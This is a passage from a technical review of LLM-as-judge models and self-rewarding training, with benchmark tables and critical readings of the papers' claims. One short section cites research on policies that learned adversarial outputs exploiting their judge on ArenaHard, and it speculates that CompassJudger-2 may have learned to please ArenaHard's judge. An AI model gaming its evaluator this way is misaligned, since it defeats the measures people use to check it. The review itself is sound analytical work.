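The claim rests on a rise in the judging score from 0.693 to 0.697, which appears to come from one training run of each kind and is reported without error bars. Cao and colleagues describe the score as covering both RewardBench and JudgerBench, but 0.697 is the released model's score on JudgerBench alone, and its average over the two is 0.764. If the figure is the JudgerBench score, 12 more correct verdicts among the roughly 750 English pairs in part A would account for the whole improvement.

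Evaluating the same model twice can produce a larger difference. Zhang and colleagues report two RewardBench scores for the finished CompassJudger-1 7B, 80.7% in one table and 83.2% in another. When they removed general instruction data from their own training set, they found that it had "minimal impact on judge ability". The earlier experiment is better read as showing that ordinary data did no visible harm to judging, which is still useful to know given the risk that ordinary training weakens a judge.

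The gain in ordinary ability was larger. Cao and colleagues reused the four tests from part B, this time scoring the model's own answers, and the average rose from 0.490 to 0.528. The score on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 0.487 to 0.562, and the score on AlignBench, which tests Chinese conversation, rose from 0.590 to 0.624. WildBench rose from −0.071 to 0.015. Only FoFo, which tests whether a model follows prescribed formats, fell, from 0.750 to 0.740. The reported averages aren't the plain means of these four scores, which are 0.439 and 0.485, but both measures improved by about 0.04 or 0.05.

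More surprisingly, the model still gave usable answers on four chat tests after training without any general instruction data. It had seen only judging tasks since pretraining, so it might have been expected to answer every request with a verdict. A varied set of judging tasks may include a good deal of practice at ordinary answering, because critiques are explanatory prose and some judging prompts ask for the judge's own answer before the comparison.

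### Specialists on unfamiliar formats

Cao and colleagues compared their models with two recent single-purpose judges. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, from SkyworkAI, was the best text-generating judge of its size on RewardBench. Meta trained the other, a 70-billion-parameter judge, with the method introduced in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024). The accuracy and correlation columns refer to part B.

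| Judge | RewardBench | JudgerBench | Part A, English | Part A, Chinese | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | 0.789 | 0.641 | 0.567 | 0.535 | 0.590 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5-72B chat | 0.832 | 0.706 | 0.615 | 0.590 | 0.681 | 0.937 |
| CompassJudger-1 7B | 0.831 | 0.697 | 0.570 | 0.583 | 0.687 | 0.948 |
| CompassJudger-1 32B | 0.854 | 0.727 | 0.614 | 0.612 | 0.720 | 0.963 |
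| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.890 | – | 0.630 | 0.605 | – | – |
| Self-taught 70B | 0.900 | 0.620 | 0.443 | 0.570 | 0.598 | 0.869 |
| GPT-4o | 0.867 | 0.818 | 0.664 | 0.608 | 1 | 1 |

Two specialist judges, Skywork's and Meta's, beat the largest CompassJudger-1 on RewardBench. Their whole lead comes from the Chat Hard section, where the 32B CompassJudger-1 scored 0.656, Skywork's judge 0.814 and Meta's 0.851. On the other three sections combined, the 32B model was very slightly ahead of both. Cao and colleagues suspect that the specialists' training was fitted too closely to Chat Hard. SkyworkAI says it checked its training data for RewardBench material and found none. Even without such material, the specialists' training could plausibly have given them an advantage, because Chat Hard includes answers built to fool judges, and both were trained on good answers to a slightly different question from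 the one the user asked.

Skywork's judge failed at part B altogether. On the chord question, the prompt told it to write its own progression, compare the two answers with it, explain its view and end with one of five labels. It wrote only "A" in brackets, which was not one of the labels. Cao and colleagues could not score outputs like this. On the human votes in part A, where a letter was enough, the same judge did as well as CompassJudger-1 32B, which is four times its size. It had learned to judge well in one format but had trouble with others, much like Prometheus a year earlier.

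The choice of the 8B model was a little unfair to SkyworkAI. According to the company's *Introduction to Skywork Critic Series Models*, models of that size struggle to write reliable judgements, and SkyworkAI used only its 70B version for this. Zhang and colleagues later tested the 70B version and found a similar imbalance. It had the highest RewardBench score of all the judges they compared, 93.3%, but averaged 65.5% over four judging tests, against 71.6% for CompassJudger-1 32B.

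Wang and colleagues built Meta's judge from a Llama 3 chat model. For each user request, another model wrote a good answer and then an answer to a subtly altered request, which served as the worse one. The judge generated up to 15 written judgements of each pair. The researchers kept one that picked the right answer, trained on the judgements they had kept, and repeated the process. After five rounds, RewardBench accuracy had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%, but agreement with human votes on MT-Bench had risen only from 77.8% to 78.9%. Cao and colleagues tested a version built on the newer Llama 3.1.

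Every judgement in that training included reasons, so the judge had not learned to output bare letters. But it always used the same prompt and chose between two answers, with no ties or grades. On part B, it agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often than the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B did, a general model a tenth of its size, and less often than the smallest CompassJudger-1 did. It could evidently follow the formats to some extent, although Cao and colleagues write as if neither specialist could. Its English score on part A, 0.443, is below chance, which suggests a bias or unreadable outputs more than an inability to tell good answers from bad. Without a test of the Llama model it was trained from, we can't tell how much of its weakness came from judge training.

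Cao and colleagues argue that a judge needs to be good at general tasks to handle unfamiliar evaluations, but their comparison better supports a narrower claim, that a judge needs training in many judging formats. SkyworkAI had also mixed in chat data to protect its judge's conversational ability, yet the 8B model still did not follow the instructions in part B. The version of CompassJudger-1 trained without general instruction data scored 0.693 on JudgerBench, almost as high as the released version, so it must have followed most of the prescribed formats. The varied judging data seems to have kept the judge flexible, while the general data mainly improved its ordinary answers.

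### Against the Qwen chat models

Anyone can prompt an existing chat model to judge, so judge training is worthwhile only if it produces a better judge. The 7B CompassJudger-1 beat Qwen2.5-7B's chat version by 4.2 points on RewardBench and 5.6 on JudgerBench. Most of the JudgerBench gain came from closer agreement with GPT-4o, which rose by nearly 10 points. Agreement with Chinese voters rose by 4.8 points and agreement with English-speaking voters by 0.3, which is no measurable change. Cao and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5-32B's chat version, the natural comparison for their best judge.

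Zhang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, filled this gap in 2025 by testing the older judges alongside their new one. JudgerBenchV2 replaces GPT-4o's verdicts with the majority verdict of three other models. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the factually correct answer, and RMB includes tasks where the judge picks the best of several answers through repeated comparisons. The scores are percentages, except on JudgerBenchV2, which subtracts a penalty when a judge ranks the tested models differently from the reference.

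| Model | JudgerBenchV2 | JudgeBench | RMB | RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | 57.1 | 23.2 | 69.0 | 79.7 | 57.3 |
| CompassJudger-1 7B | 58.0 | 46.0 | 38.2 | 80.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B chat | 63.0 | 59.8 | 75.0 | 85.6 | 70.9 |
| CompassJudger-1 32B | 60.3 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 86.2 | 71.6 |

At 32 billion parameters, the judge trained on 900,000 examples averaged less than a point above the ordinary chat model and scored below it on JudgerBenchV2. The 7B judge scored twice as high as the chat model on JudgeBench, but so much lower on RMB that its average was also lower. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the drop on RMB, which did not occur with the 32B judge. The 7B model's earlier large gain in agreement with GPT-4o shrank to less than a point when other models supplied the reference, though the scoring formula had also changed.

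The released CompassJudger-1 models have not been compared with Qwen's chat versions on ordinary tasks such as mathematics, code or conversation. Cao and colleagues suggest that judging data can strengthen a model's reasoning and its ability to follow instructions, but they do not measure this effect, and their only chat scores compare two versions of their own 7B model. Zhang and colleagues ran such tests on their newer judge but left out CompassJudger-1.

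## RISE-Judge and CompassJudger-2 tested on ordinary tasks

In 2025, two Chinese research teams each trained a judge from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and compared it with Alibaba's own chat version on ordinary tasks. Cao and colleagues had not made this comparison for CompassJudger-1. The RISE-Judge team reported that its model was about as capable as the chat model. Five months later, the CompassJudger-2 team tested both judges and found RISE-Judge much worse than the chat model at following instructions and answering difficult requests.

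### How RISE-Judge learned to judge

Jiachen Yu, Shaoning Sun and colleagues, from China Telecom and several research institutions, presented RISE-Judge in the February 2025 paper *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with no chat training, and trained it in two stages.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 20,000 examples, with judgements written by GPT-4o. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o had to analyse both step by step, point out any errors and then give a verdict. It judged every pair in both orders, and Yu and colleagues kept its judgements only if both verdicts matched the known label. They also varied the judging prompts automatically: about 60% were in Chinese, 10% asked for output in a structured data format and 5% had entirely new criteria. For every four judging examples, they added roughly one ordinary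 chat example to preserve the model's basic abilities. If that ratio applies to the 20,000 examples, about 4,000 of them were ordinary chat.

The second stage used the pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly or inconsistently. The partly trained judge wrote six judgements of each, and the team matched judgements that reached the right verdict with judgements that reached the wrong one. DPO on 20,000 of these matched judgements then made the right ones more likely. With $h_w$ and $h_l$ as the log-ratios of the right and wrong judgement, and $\pi(j_w \mid x)$ as the probability of the right judgement after prompt $x$, the loss for each example is

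$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big) - \alpha \log \pi(j_w \mid x), \qquad \beta = 0.1,\ \alpha = 0.2.$$

The first term is ordinary DPO, which depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If training raises the log-probability of the right judgement by 5 and lowers that of the wrong one by 10, the difference is 15. The difference is also 15 if training lowers the right judgement by 5 and the wrong one by 20, even though the model is then less likely to write either. The added likelihood term penalises the second outcome more. The right judgement's log-probability is 10 lower than in the first, so the loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 higher.

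Yu and colleagues measured what each stage contributed on RewardBench.

| Starting model | Judge training | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat version | None | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, pretrained | Supervised stage only | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat version | DPO stage only | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, pretrained | Both stages | 92.7 |

The supervised stage brought the pretrained model to about the level of the chat version, and DPO produced most of the gain beyond that. The last two rows differ by less than a point and start from different models, so they are weak evidence that the supervised stage prepares a model for DPO better than Alibaba's chat training does. The finished judge's largest gain over the chat version was in the Reasoning section, from 87.5 to 98.8, and its Chat score did not change.

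An earlier judge, Con-J, also gained little from imitation and much more from DPO. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the chat version of Qwen2-7B on its own judgements. They sampled eight judgements of each pair of answers. Because all eight sometimes agreed, they also told the model to favour the better answer once and the worse answer once, to get both a correct and an incorrect judgement. On their mathematics test, imitating the correct judgements raised accuracy only from 63.4% to 64.2%, while DPO on correct and incorrect ones raised it to 85.0%. Ye and colleagues think that imitation mainly teaches phrases common to good and bad judgements, such as "has logical errors".

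As DPO on verdicts made Con-J's verdicts more accurate, its reasons also became more accurate but matched the verdicts less well. In one example, Con-J called the first of two answers "straightforward and accurate" and then chose the second, which was correct.

### RISE-Judge as a trainer

Yu and colleagues also used RISE-Judge's verdicts to train another model. For each prompt, one of their internal chat models generated 16 answers. RISE-Judge compared the answers in an elimination tournament, and the two best and two worst became preference pairs for DPO. They repeated this with GPT-4o as the judge and tested the resulting models on AlignBench, where GPT-4o graded the answers out of 10.

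The average grade was 7.20 before training, 7.40 after training with GPT-4o's labels and 7.60 with RISE-Judge's. These averages contain an error, because each is lower than both of the scores it should average. On those scores, the model trained with RISE-Judge's labels beat the one trained with GPT-4o's by only 0.02 for language and 0.11 for reasoning, so it is safer to conclude that the two sets of labels were about equally useful. GPT-4o also graded the answers, which should, if anything, have favoured the model trained with its labels.

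This experiment is better evidence of a useful reward than a RewardBench score because it involves training a policy. But RISE-Judge did not train itself. "RISE" stands for "Reinforcement learning for Incremental Self-Evolution", but Yu and colleagues describe learning from the model's own feedback as a goal they have not yet reached.

### The first ordinary tests

Yu and colleagues ran RISE-Judge, CompassJudger-1 and Qwen's chat version on seven tests of ordinary ability. MMLU is the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and CMMLU and C-Eval are Chinese equivalents. BBH tests reasoning and GSM tests school mathematics. AlignBench and MT-Bench contain open questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The table shows scores for those two tests on a scale of 100.

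| Test | Qwen2.5-32B chat | RISE-Judge 32B | CompassJudger-1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.1 | 82.4 | 83.4 |
| CMMLU | 80.6 | 83.6 | 81.3 |
| C-Eval | 82.3 | 83.4 | 81.1 |
| BBH | 81.2 | 81.2 | 80.1 |
| GSM | 92.2 | 91.4 | 91.7 |
| AlignBench | 74.1 | 73.1 | 75.0 |
| MT-Bench | 88.2 | 88.9 | 86.3 |
| Average | 83.1 | 83.4 | 82.7 |

RISE-Judge's small lead comes from the two Chinese exams. Without them, it would average 83.4 and the chat version 83.8. CompassJudger-1 is also close to the chat version, so neither judge loses much on tests like these.

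Yu and colleagues went further, arguing that a small amount of good judging data can improve general ability about as much as large-scale chat training does, perhaps because step-by-step criticism is practice in reasoning. When they published the paper in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, they still claimed in the abstract that their method improves general abilities.

The table can't show this because it has no row for the pretrained model. A network learns most of what it needs for a multiple-choice exam in pretraining, so the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B might already have scored almost as well. Yu and colleagues also didn't train a version on the ordinary chat examples alone, which would have shown whether the judging examples added anything. On MT-Bench, they used only the first turn of each conversation because their training data had no multi-turn conversations.

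### Rewarding the verdict

Zhang and colleagues presented CompassJudger-2 in July 2025, in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Like its predecessor's, its training set combines judge data, reward data and general instruction data, but the reward data now includes reasons for each preference. Qwen2.5-72B judged each preference pair by following a fixed outline in which it stated what the user wanted, listed the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, reasoned from these and chose one. Zhang and colleagues generated eight judgements at a time and discarded those with the wrong verdict (rejection sampling). They also added judgements of exam answers whose correctness was known, and pairs in which the prompt specified a preferred style.

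A written judgement may contain hundreds of tokens, but only one is the verdict, and supervised fine-tuning gives it no more weight than the others. Zhang and colleagues therefore defined a verifiable reward, 1 if the verdict token matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. From this they derived a loss, the negative log probability of the correct verdict given the prompt and the written reasons. Supervised fine-tuning already includes this quantity, so adding the loss just counts the verdict token twice.

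They then tried three replacements for the loss on that token. The most successful was a margin loss. With $v^+$ for the correct verdict and $v^-$ for a wrong one, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\ \gamma - \log \pi(v^+) + \log \pi(v^-)\big), \qquad \gamma = 10,$$

averaged over the examples. Suppose the model gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1. The ordinary loss is then only about 0.1, and it pushes the model less and less as the probability approaches 1. The logarithms differ by about 2.2, so the margin loss is 7.8. It keeps pushing equally hard until the difference reaches 10, which makes the correct verdict about 22,000 times as likely as the wrong one.

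This method is closer to supervised training with special treatment for one token, though Zhang and colleagues describe it in terms of reinforcement learning. In full reinforcement learning, the model would write its own judgements during training, and the reward would also affect the reasons it gives. CompassJudger-2 instead learned its reasons by imitating successful judgements from a larger model.

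The team compared the losses on the 7B model. The baseline has the same training data but no special loss for the verdict.

| Loss on the verdict | JudgerBenchV2 | JudgeBench | RMB | RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.2 | 61.8 | 68.1 | 89.5 | 69.9 |
| DPO without a reference model | 60.6 | 61.1 | 66.4 | 90.1 | 69.5 |
| Rescaled probabilities | 59.4 | 62.4 | 67.8 | 90.3 | 70.0 |
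| Margin | 60.5 | 63.1 | 73.9 | 91.0 | 72.1 |

Only the margin loss clearly improved the average, by 2.2 points, and about two-thirds of that gain came from RMB. Qwen's 7B chat version averages 57.3 on these tests, so the training data had already added 12.6 points before the margin loss. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison at 32 billion parameters.

### JudgerBenchV2

For JudgerBenchV2, Zhang and colleagues chose 100 real user requests in Chinese and English for each of ten kinds of task. Ten models answered them, and the judge being tested compares each answer with one from GPT-4o-mini. Two DeepSeek models and Qwen3-235B also judge every pair, and their majority verdict is the reference.

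Each published score is the mean of two numbers. The first is the judge's accuracy against the reference, and the second is 100 minus a penalty for ranking the ten models differently or giving them different numbers of wins. CompassJudger-2 7B, for instance, had an accuracy of 78.0 and a penalty of 57.0, so its score is the mean of 78.0 and 43.0, which is 60.5. Oddly, the penalty divides a judge's errors in the numbers of wins by that judge's own largest error, so a judge that gives every model 5 wins too many loses as much on this part as one that gives every model 100 too many.

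| Model | JudgerBenchV2 | JudgeBench | RMB | RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | 57.1 | 23.2 | 69.0 | 79.7 | 57.3 |
| RISE-Judge 7B | 46.1 | 40.5 | 72.6 | 88.2 | 61.6 |
| CompassJudger-2 7B | 60.5 | 63.1 | 73.9 | 91.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B chat | 63.0 | 59.8 | 75.0 | 85.6 | 70.9 |
| RISE-Judge 32B | 56.4 | 63.9 | 73.7 | 92.7 | 71.7 |
| CompassJudger-2 32B | 62.2 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 73.3 |

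Judge training helped the small model much more than the large one. CompassJudger-2 7B scores 14.8 points higher on average than its chat counterpart, while the 32B version scores only 2.5 points higher. The 32B judge does better than its chat counterpart on JudgeBench and RewardBench but slightly worse on the other two tests.

Some of the gain on JudgeBench may come from overlap with the training data. JudgeBench takes some of its questions from MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues trained on judgements of answers to "MMLU", but they cite the paper that introduced MMLU-Pro. If they used MMLU-Pro, the judge may have seen some of the test questions.

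RISE-Judge 32B matches CompassJudger-2 on RewardBench but scores nearly 6 points lower on JudgerBenchV2, where it also does worse than Qwen's chat version. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is less consistent on open-ended questions, which are common among real user requests. Singh and colleagues found that judge training helped much less on new questions than on familiar ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested how the judges respond to a changed prompt by adding a sentence to the RewardBench instructions saying that users prefer more detail when both answers are correct. RISE-Judge 32B lost 10.67% on Chat Hard, while CompassJudger-2 changed less. Zhang and colleagues count the smaller change as greater consistency. That is fair if one answer is wrong, because the added sentence shouldn't apply. But if both are acceptable, a judge that follows the new instruction may have to pick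 the answer that the original label marks as worse, so a stable score doesn't always mean that a judge has followed its prompt.

In another experiment, three chat models revised their answers using critiques from the judges. With critiques from CompassJudger-2 7B, the average score over three conversation tests rose for all three models, by 1.0 to 3.1 points. With critiques from RISE-Judge 7B, it rose by 0.2 points for one model and fell by about 2 points for the other two.

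In one example, a user asks for a winter poem in sentences of exactly five words, without the word "snow". RISE-Judge suggests adding "snow". CompassJudger-2 avoids that mistake. Both judges praise the poem for keeping to five words per sentence, although four of its five sentences have only four words.

### The second ordinary tests

Zhang and colleagues tested the judges on a different set of ordinary tasks. GPQA Diamond contains hard science questions, AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

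| Model | IFEval | ArenaHard | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | 73.20 | 47.86 | 55.43 | 34.85 | 12.57 | 6.67 |
| Con-J 7B | 54.90 | 23.49 | 44.74 | 27.27 | 6.59 | 3.33 |
| RISE-Judge 7B | 44.18 | 35.99 | 51.56 | 32.32 | 12.57 | 6.67 |
| CompassJudger-2 7B | 74.49 | 53.49 | 52.55 | 39.39 | 14.37 | 6.67 |
| Qwen2.5-32B chat | 79.85 | 70.16 | 68.92 | 42.93 | 30.54 | 16.67 |
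| RISE-Judge 32B | 62.85 | 61.52 | 67.88 | 42.93 | 27.54 | 6.67 |
| CompassJudger-2 32B | 79.48 | 83.31 | 69.22 | 50.51 | 25.15 | 16.67 |

RISE-Judge 32B scores 17 points lower than the chat version on IFEval and nearly 9 points lower on ArenaHard. CompassJudger-2 32B keeps its score on IFEval, gains 13 points on ArenaHard and loses 5 on LiveCodeBench.

Several of these differences rest on few questions. AIME has 30 problems, so RISE-Judge solved two and the chat version five. The LiveCodeBench scores are consistent with a set of 167 problems, of which CompassJudger-2 solved 42 and the chat version 51. That gap could be chance, and the 7B CompassJudger-2 did slightly better than its chat counterpart. RISE-Judge's loss on IFEval is much less likely to be chance, since it amounts to about 92 of 541 prompts and the 7B version lost even more.

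The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions. They nearly agree on exam questions, since RISE-Judge 32B was 0.7 points behind the chat version on MMLU and 1.0 behind on MMLU-Pro. Yu and colleagues' claim of equal ability holds for knowledge and school mathematics, but they had no instruction-following test like IFEval. On conversation, RISE-Judge is level with the chat version on MT-Bench, where both score almost 90, but clearly behind on ArenaHard, which has harder requests.

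### Different starting points

RISE-Judge may have scored low on IFEval because it never learned to follow instructions as well as Qwen's chat version, rather than because judge training damaged that ability. The model card *RISE Judge Qwen2.5 7B* lists pretrained models as the starting point for both sizes, while OpenCompass lists Qwen's chat versions for both sizes of CompassJudger-2. Alibaba had trained those chat versions on more than a million supervised examples and then with DPO and GRPO. RISE-Judge had perhaps 4,000 ordinary examples.

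Con-J offers some support for this reading. It comes from the older Qwen2, so it should not be compared with the Qwen2.5 chat version, even though that comparison makes it look like the most damaged judge in the table. Its IFEval and ArenaHard scores are close to those Alibaba reports for the Qwen2 chat model it started from. Ye and colleagues trained the public version of Con-J only on judgements, with no general instruction data. A chat model can apparently learn to judge through DPO and still follow instructions about as well as before.

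Judge training may still have somewhat harmed RISE-Judge's performance on ordinary tasks. Its DPO stage consisted entirely of judging, and the 7B version had more judging data than the 32B version and a larger deficit on IFEval. Testing the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B with only the DPO stage added could have helped settle the question, but Yu and colleagues tested that model only on RewardBench, to save costs. As of October 2026, neither team seems to have published a successor, and no independent group seems to have rerun either set of ordinary tests.

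Besides starting from a chat model, CompassJudger-2 was trained on general instruction data, which helped preserve its ordinary ability. When Zhang and colleagues trained a version without this data, ordinary ability fell while judging hardly changed, much as Cao and colleagues had found with CompassJudger-1. So even a judge that starts from a chat model can benefit from ordinary examples. Con-J may have done well without them because its training was gentler. It learned from its own judgements, and DPO penalised it for moving too far from the starting model.

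### The gain on ArenaHard

CompassJudger-2 32B scores 13 points higher on ArenaHard than the chat model it came from. Zhang and colleagues claim a strong correlation between judging and general ability, based on this gain and a higher GPQA score. RISE-Judge doesn't fit that claim well, since it is a better judge than Qwen's chat version on RewardBench but a worse chat model.

The gain also has other possible explanations. A language model scores the answers on ArenaHard, and Zhang and colleagues used ArenaHard's judging prompt, among others, to vary their training data. CompassJudger-2 was therefore trained on the instructions that ArenaHard's judge receives, and may have learned to write answers that such a judge scores highly.

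*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies that did well on ArenaHard by learning to produce adversarial outputs, which exploit weaknesses in judges of this kind. Those policies were trained directly against a judge, unlike CompassJudger-2, so the finding is a reason for caution about the test and not evidence that CompassJudger-2 exploits a judge in the same way.

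The rise on GPQA, from 85 to 100 correct answers out of 198, can't come from a judge model's preferences, because the questions have fixed answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the judgements selected by rejection sampling helped on both GPQA and ArenaHard. Practice in criticising answers may have caused this improvement. But Qwen2.5-72B wrote those judgements, so the 32B model also had a large amount of careful reasoning from a bigger model to imitate. Zhang and colleagues did not include a comparison with the same amount of ordinary reasoning text from Qwen2.5-72B, which would separate the two effects.

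## Self-Rewarding Language Models and training on one's own scores

RISE-Judge's verdicts trained a different model, but a model that can both answer and judge could instead train on the scores it gives its own answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University had already built such a system in January 2024, described in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They wanted a reward model that would keep improving during training, because a frozen one is limited by the quality of its human preference data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had earlier trained an assistant without human labels for harmful answers, but they used a language model's feedback to train a separate reward model, which then stayed fixed.

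### Seed data and the scoring prompt

Yuan and colleagues started from the pretrained Llama 2 70B. They taught it to answer with 3,200 examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. They used only the first turn of English conversations and the top-ranked answers.

Open Assistant has rankings but no written judgements, so the team had a model write them. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 on the 3,200 answers alone, then had this baseline write a justification and a score for other ranked answers. They kept a judgement only if the baseline's scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. Because the baseline gave so many 4s, they also removed some of the examples with that score. This left 1,630 judging examples, which they combined with the 3,200 answers to fine-tune the pretrained model.

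Under the judging prompt, the model writes a short justification and scores the answer out of 5, adding one point at a time. An answer earns the first point for being relevant, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the third for usefully answering the question's basic elements. The fourth is for a clear, well-organised answer written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth is for an expert, engaging answer with nothing superfluous.

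With the additive prompt, the baseline ranked 65.1% of answer pairs in the same order as humans, compared with only 26.6% with an older prompt that described five quality levels as alternatives. Yuan and colleagues think the older prompt was harder because the model could not easily break the choice between levels into smaller questions.

### One round of the loop

Each round starts with new prompts that a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote in advance. The model in training samples four answers to each prompt and scores every answer three times with the additive prompt. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores become a preference pair, unless the averages are equal. Training on these pairs with DPO produces the next model, which answers and scores the next batch of prompts.

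Suppose one of the prompts asks why ice floats. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
| Ice is lighter than water | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |
| Ice has air trapped in it | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |
| Ice floats because it is cold | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 |

The first and last answers form the pair, and the other two are not used. DPO then makes the density answer more likely relative to the coldness answer. It uses only which answer scored higher, so averages of 4.67 and 4.33 would have produced the same training example. Nothing in the loop checks whether the highest-scoring answer is correct.

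Yuan and colleagues describe three iterations, but the first is supervised training, so the model trained on its own scores only twice. These two rounds of DPO used 3,964 and 6,942 pairs. To decide when to stop training, the team saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had an outside model, Claude 2, compare each copy's answers with those of the previous one.

### What two rounds changed

AlpacaEval 2, a test of 805 user requests, measures how often GPT-4 rates a model's answer above one from GPT-4 Turbo. In the table, M1 is the model after supervised training, M2 is the model after one round of DPO, and M3 is the model after two. The last column shows how often the model ranked a pair of Open Assistant answers the same way people did.

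| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Average answer length | MT-Bench, out of 10 | Human order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without judging data | – | – | 6.85 | 65.1% |
| M1 | 9.94% | 1,092 | 6.78 | 78.7% |
| M2 | 15.38% | 1,552 | 7.01 | 80.4% |
| M3 | 20.44% | 2,552 | 7.25 | 81.7% |

In comparisons on 256 other prompts, GPT-4 preferred M2 to M1 in 55.5% of cases and M1 to M2 in 11.7%, with the rest tied. M3 beat M2 by 47.7% to 12.5%. M3's AlpacaEval score was higher than those of Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4, though all of these models have long been superseded.

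The answers also more than doubled in length, so some of the gain may reflect judges' usual bias towards longer answers, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. They compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and ranked the models in the same order as GPT-4 had. This supports GPT-4's ranking, although people may prefer longer answers too. On MT-Bench, the gains were smaller for mathematics, code and reasoning than for writing and the humanities.

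Most of the improvement in judging came before the model had trained on any of its own scores. Adding the 1,630 judging examples raised agreement with human rankings by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of DPO added only 3.0. The test set has about 190 prompts and roughly 500 pairs, so 3 points is about 15 pairs. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model gets better at judging as it gets better at following instructions, since judging is itself an instruction-following task. Their results fit this idea, but the gain is too small to establish it.

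Training on the judging examples did not noticeably harm ordinary answering. When GPT-4 compared answers from M1 and the baseline, M1 won 30.5% of the comparisons and the baseline 30.9%. M1 also scored higher on six of nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and at most 0.4 points lower on the other three. The largest difference was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where M1 solved 60.3% and the baseline 50.7%. Practising written judgements may have caused this gain, but the comparison is based on a single training run of each model.

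Training the model on its own scores had a less favourable effect on these tests. Between M1 and M3, scores fell on seven of the nine, by 1.7 to 5.8 points. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained and point out that the training prompts were mostly unlike the tests. On several of the tests, the researchers take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so it never writes an answer. The drops are still a reason not to equate a higher AlpacaEval score with greater general ability.

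The loop depended on the judging examples. When the team started from the baseline, which had not been trained on them, the model often failed to follow the scoring format, and its scores clustered at 4. Most prompts then gave no usable pair, leaving only 541 pairs in the first round instead of 3,964. The resulting models improved on the baseline but fell far behind M2 and M3.

### Training the judge as well

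Self-rewarding trains a model on pairs of answers, so any improvement in its judging is a side effect. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (July 2024), Wu, Yuan and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on self-rewarding, argued that this was why gains levelled off. They gave the model a third task, comparing its own judgements, and trained it on the results.

Training started with the chat version of Llama 3 8B, which was first fine-tuned on the judging examples from the earlier project. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times with the same five-point prompt. The average scores determined which answers were paired, as before.

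To build pairs of judgements for each prompt, Wu and colleagues chose the answer whose 11 scores varied most, since the judge was least certain about it. The model then acted as a "meta-judge", comparing two judgements of that answer at a time and choosing the one that followed the scoring rules better. Eleven judgements make 55 pairs, or 110 comparisons if the model sees each pair in both orders. The team used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the results into a rating for each judgement, giving less weight to wins in whichever position won more often. The highest-rated and lowest-rated judgements formed a preference pair, and the team used DPO to train the model on both the judgement pairs and the answer pairs.

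They also tried to stop answers from growing longer. With $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ as the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, they treated all answers scoring at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}$$

as about equally good and chose the shortest. They treated the answers near the bottom in the same way but took the longest as the rejected one. If the scores range from 3.8 to 4.8 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the preferred answer is the shortest one scoring 4.4 or more, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring 4.2 or less. Setting $\rho$ to 0 turns the control off.

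The baseline in the comparison below is ordinary self-rewarding from the same starting model. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, which adjust for differences in response length. Agreement means agreement with human rankings of Open Assistant answers.

| Round | AlpacaEval, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval, meta-rewarding | Agreement, self-rewarding | Agreement, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
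| Before DPO | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

The original Llama chat model scored 22.9% on AlpacaEval, so both methods helped considerably. Average answer length stayed near 2,000 characters, which suggests the length control worked. On Arena-Hard, which has harder requests, meta-rewarding scored 29.1% and self-rewarding 27.3%, but each score has a margin of error of about two points.

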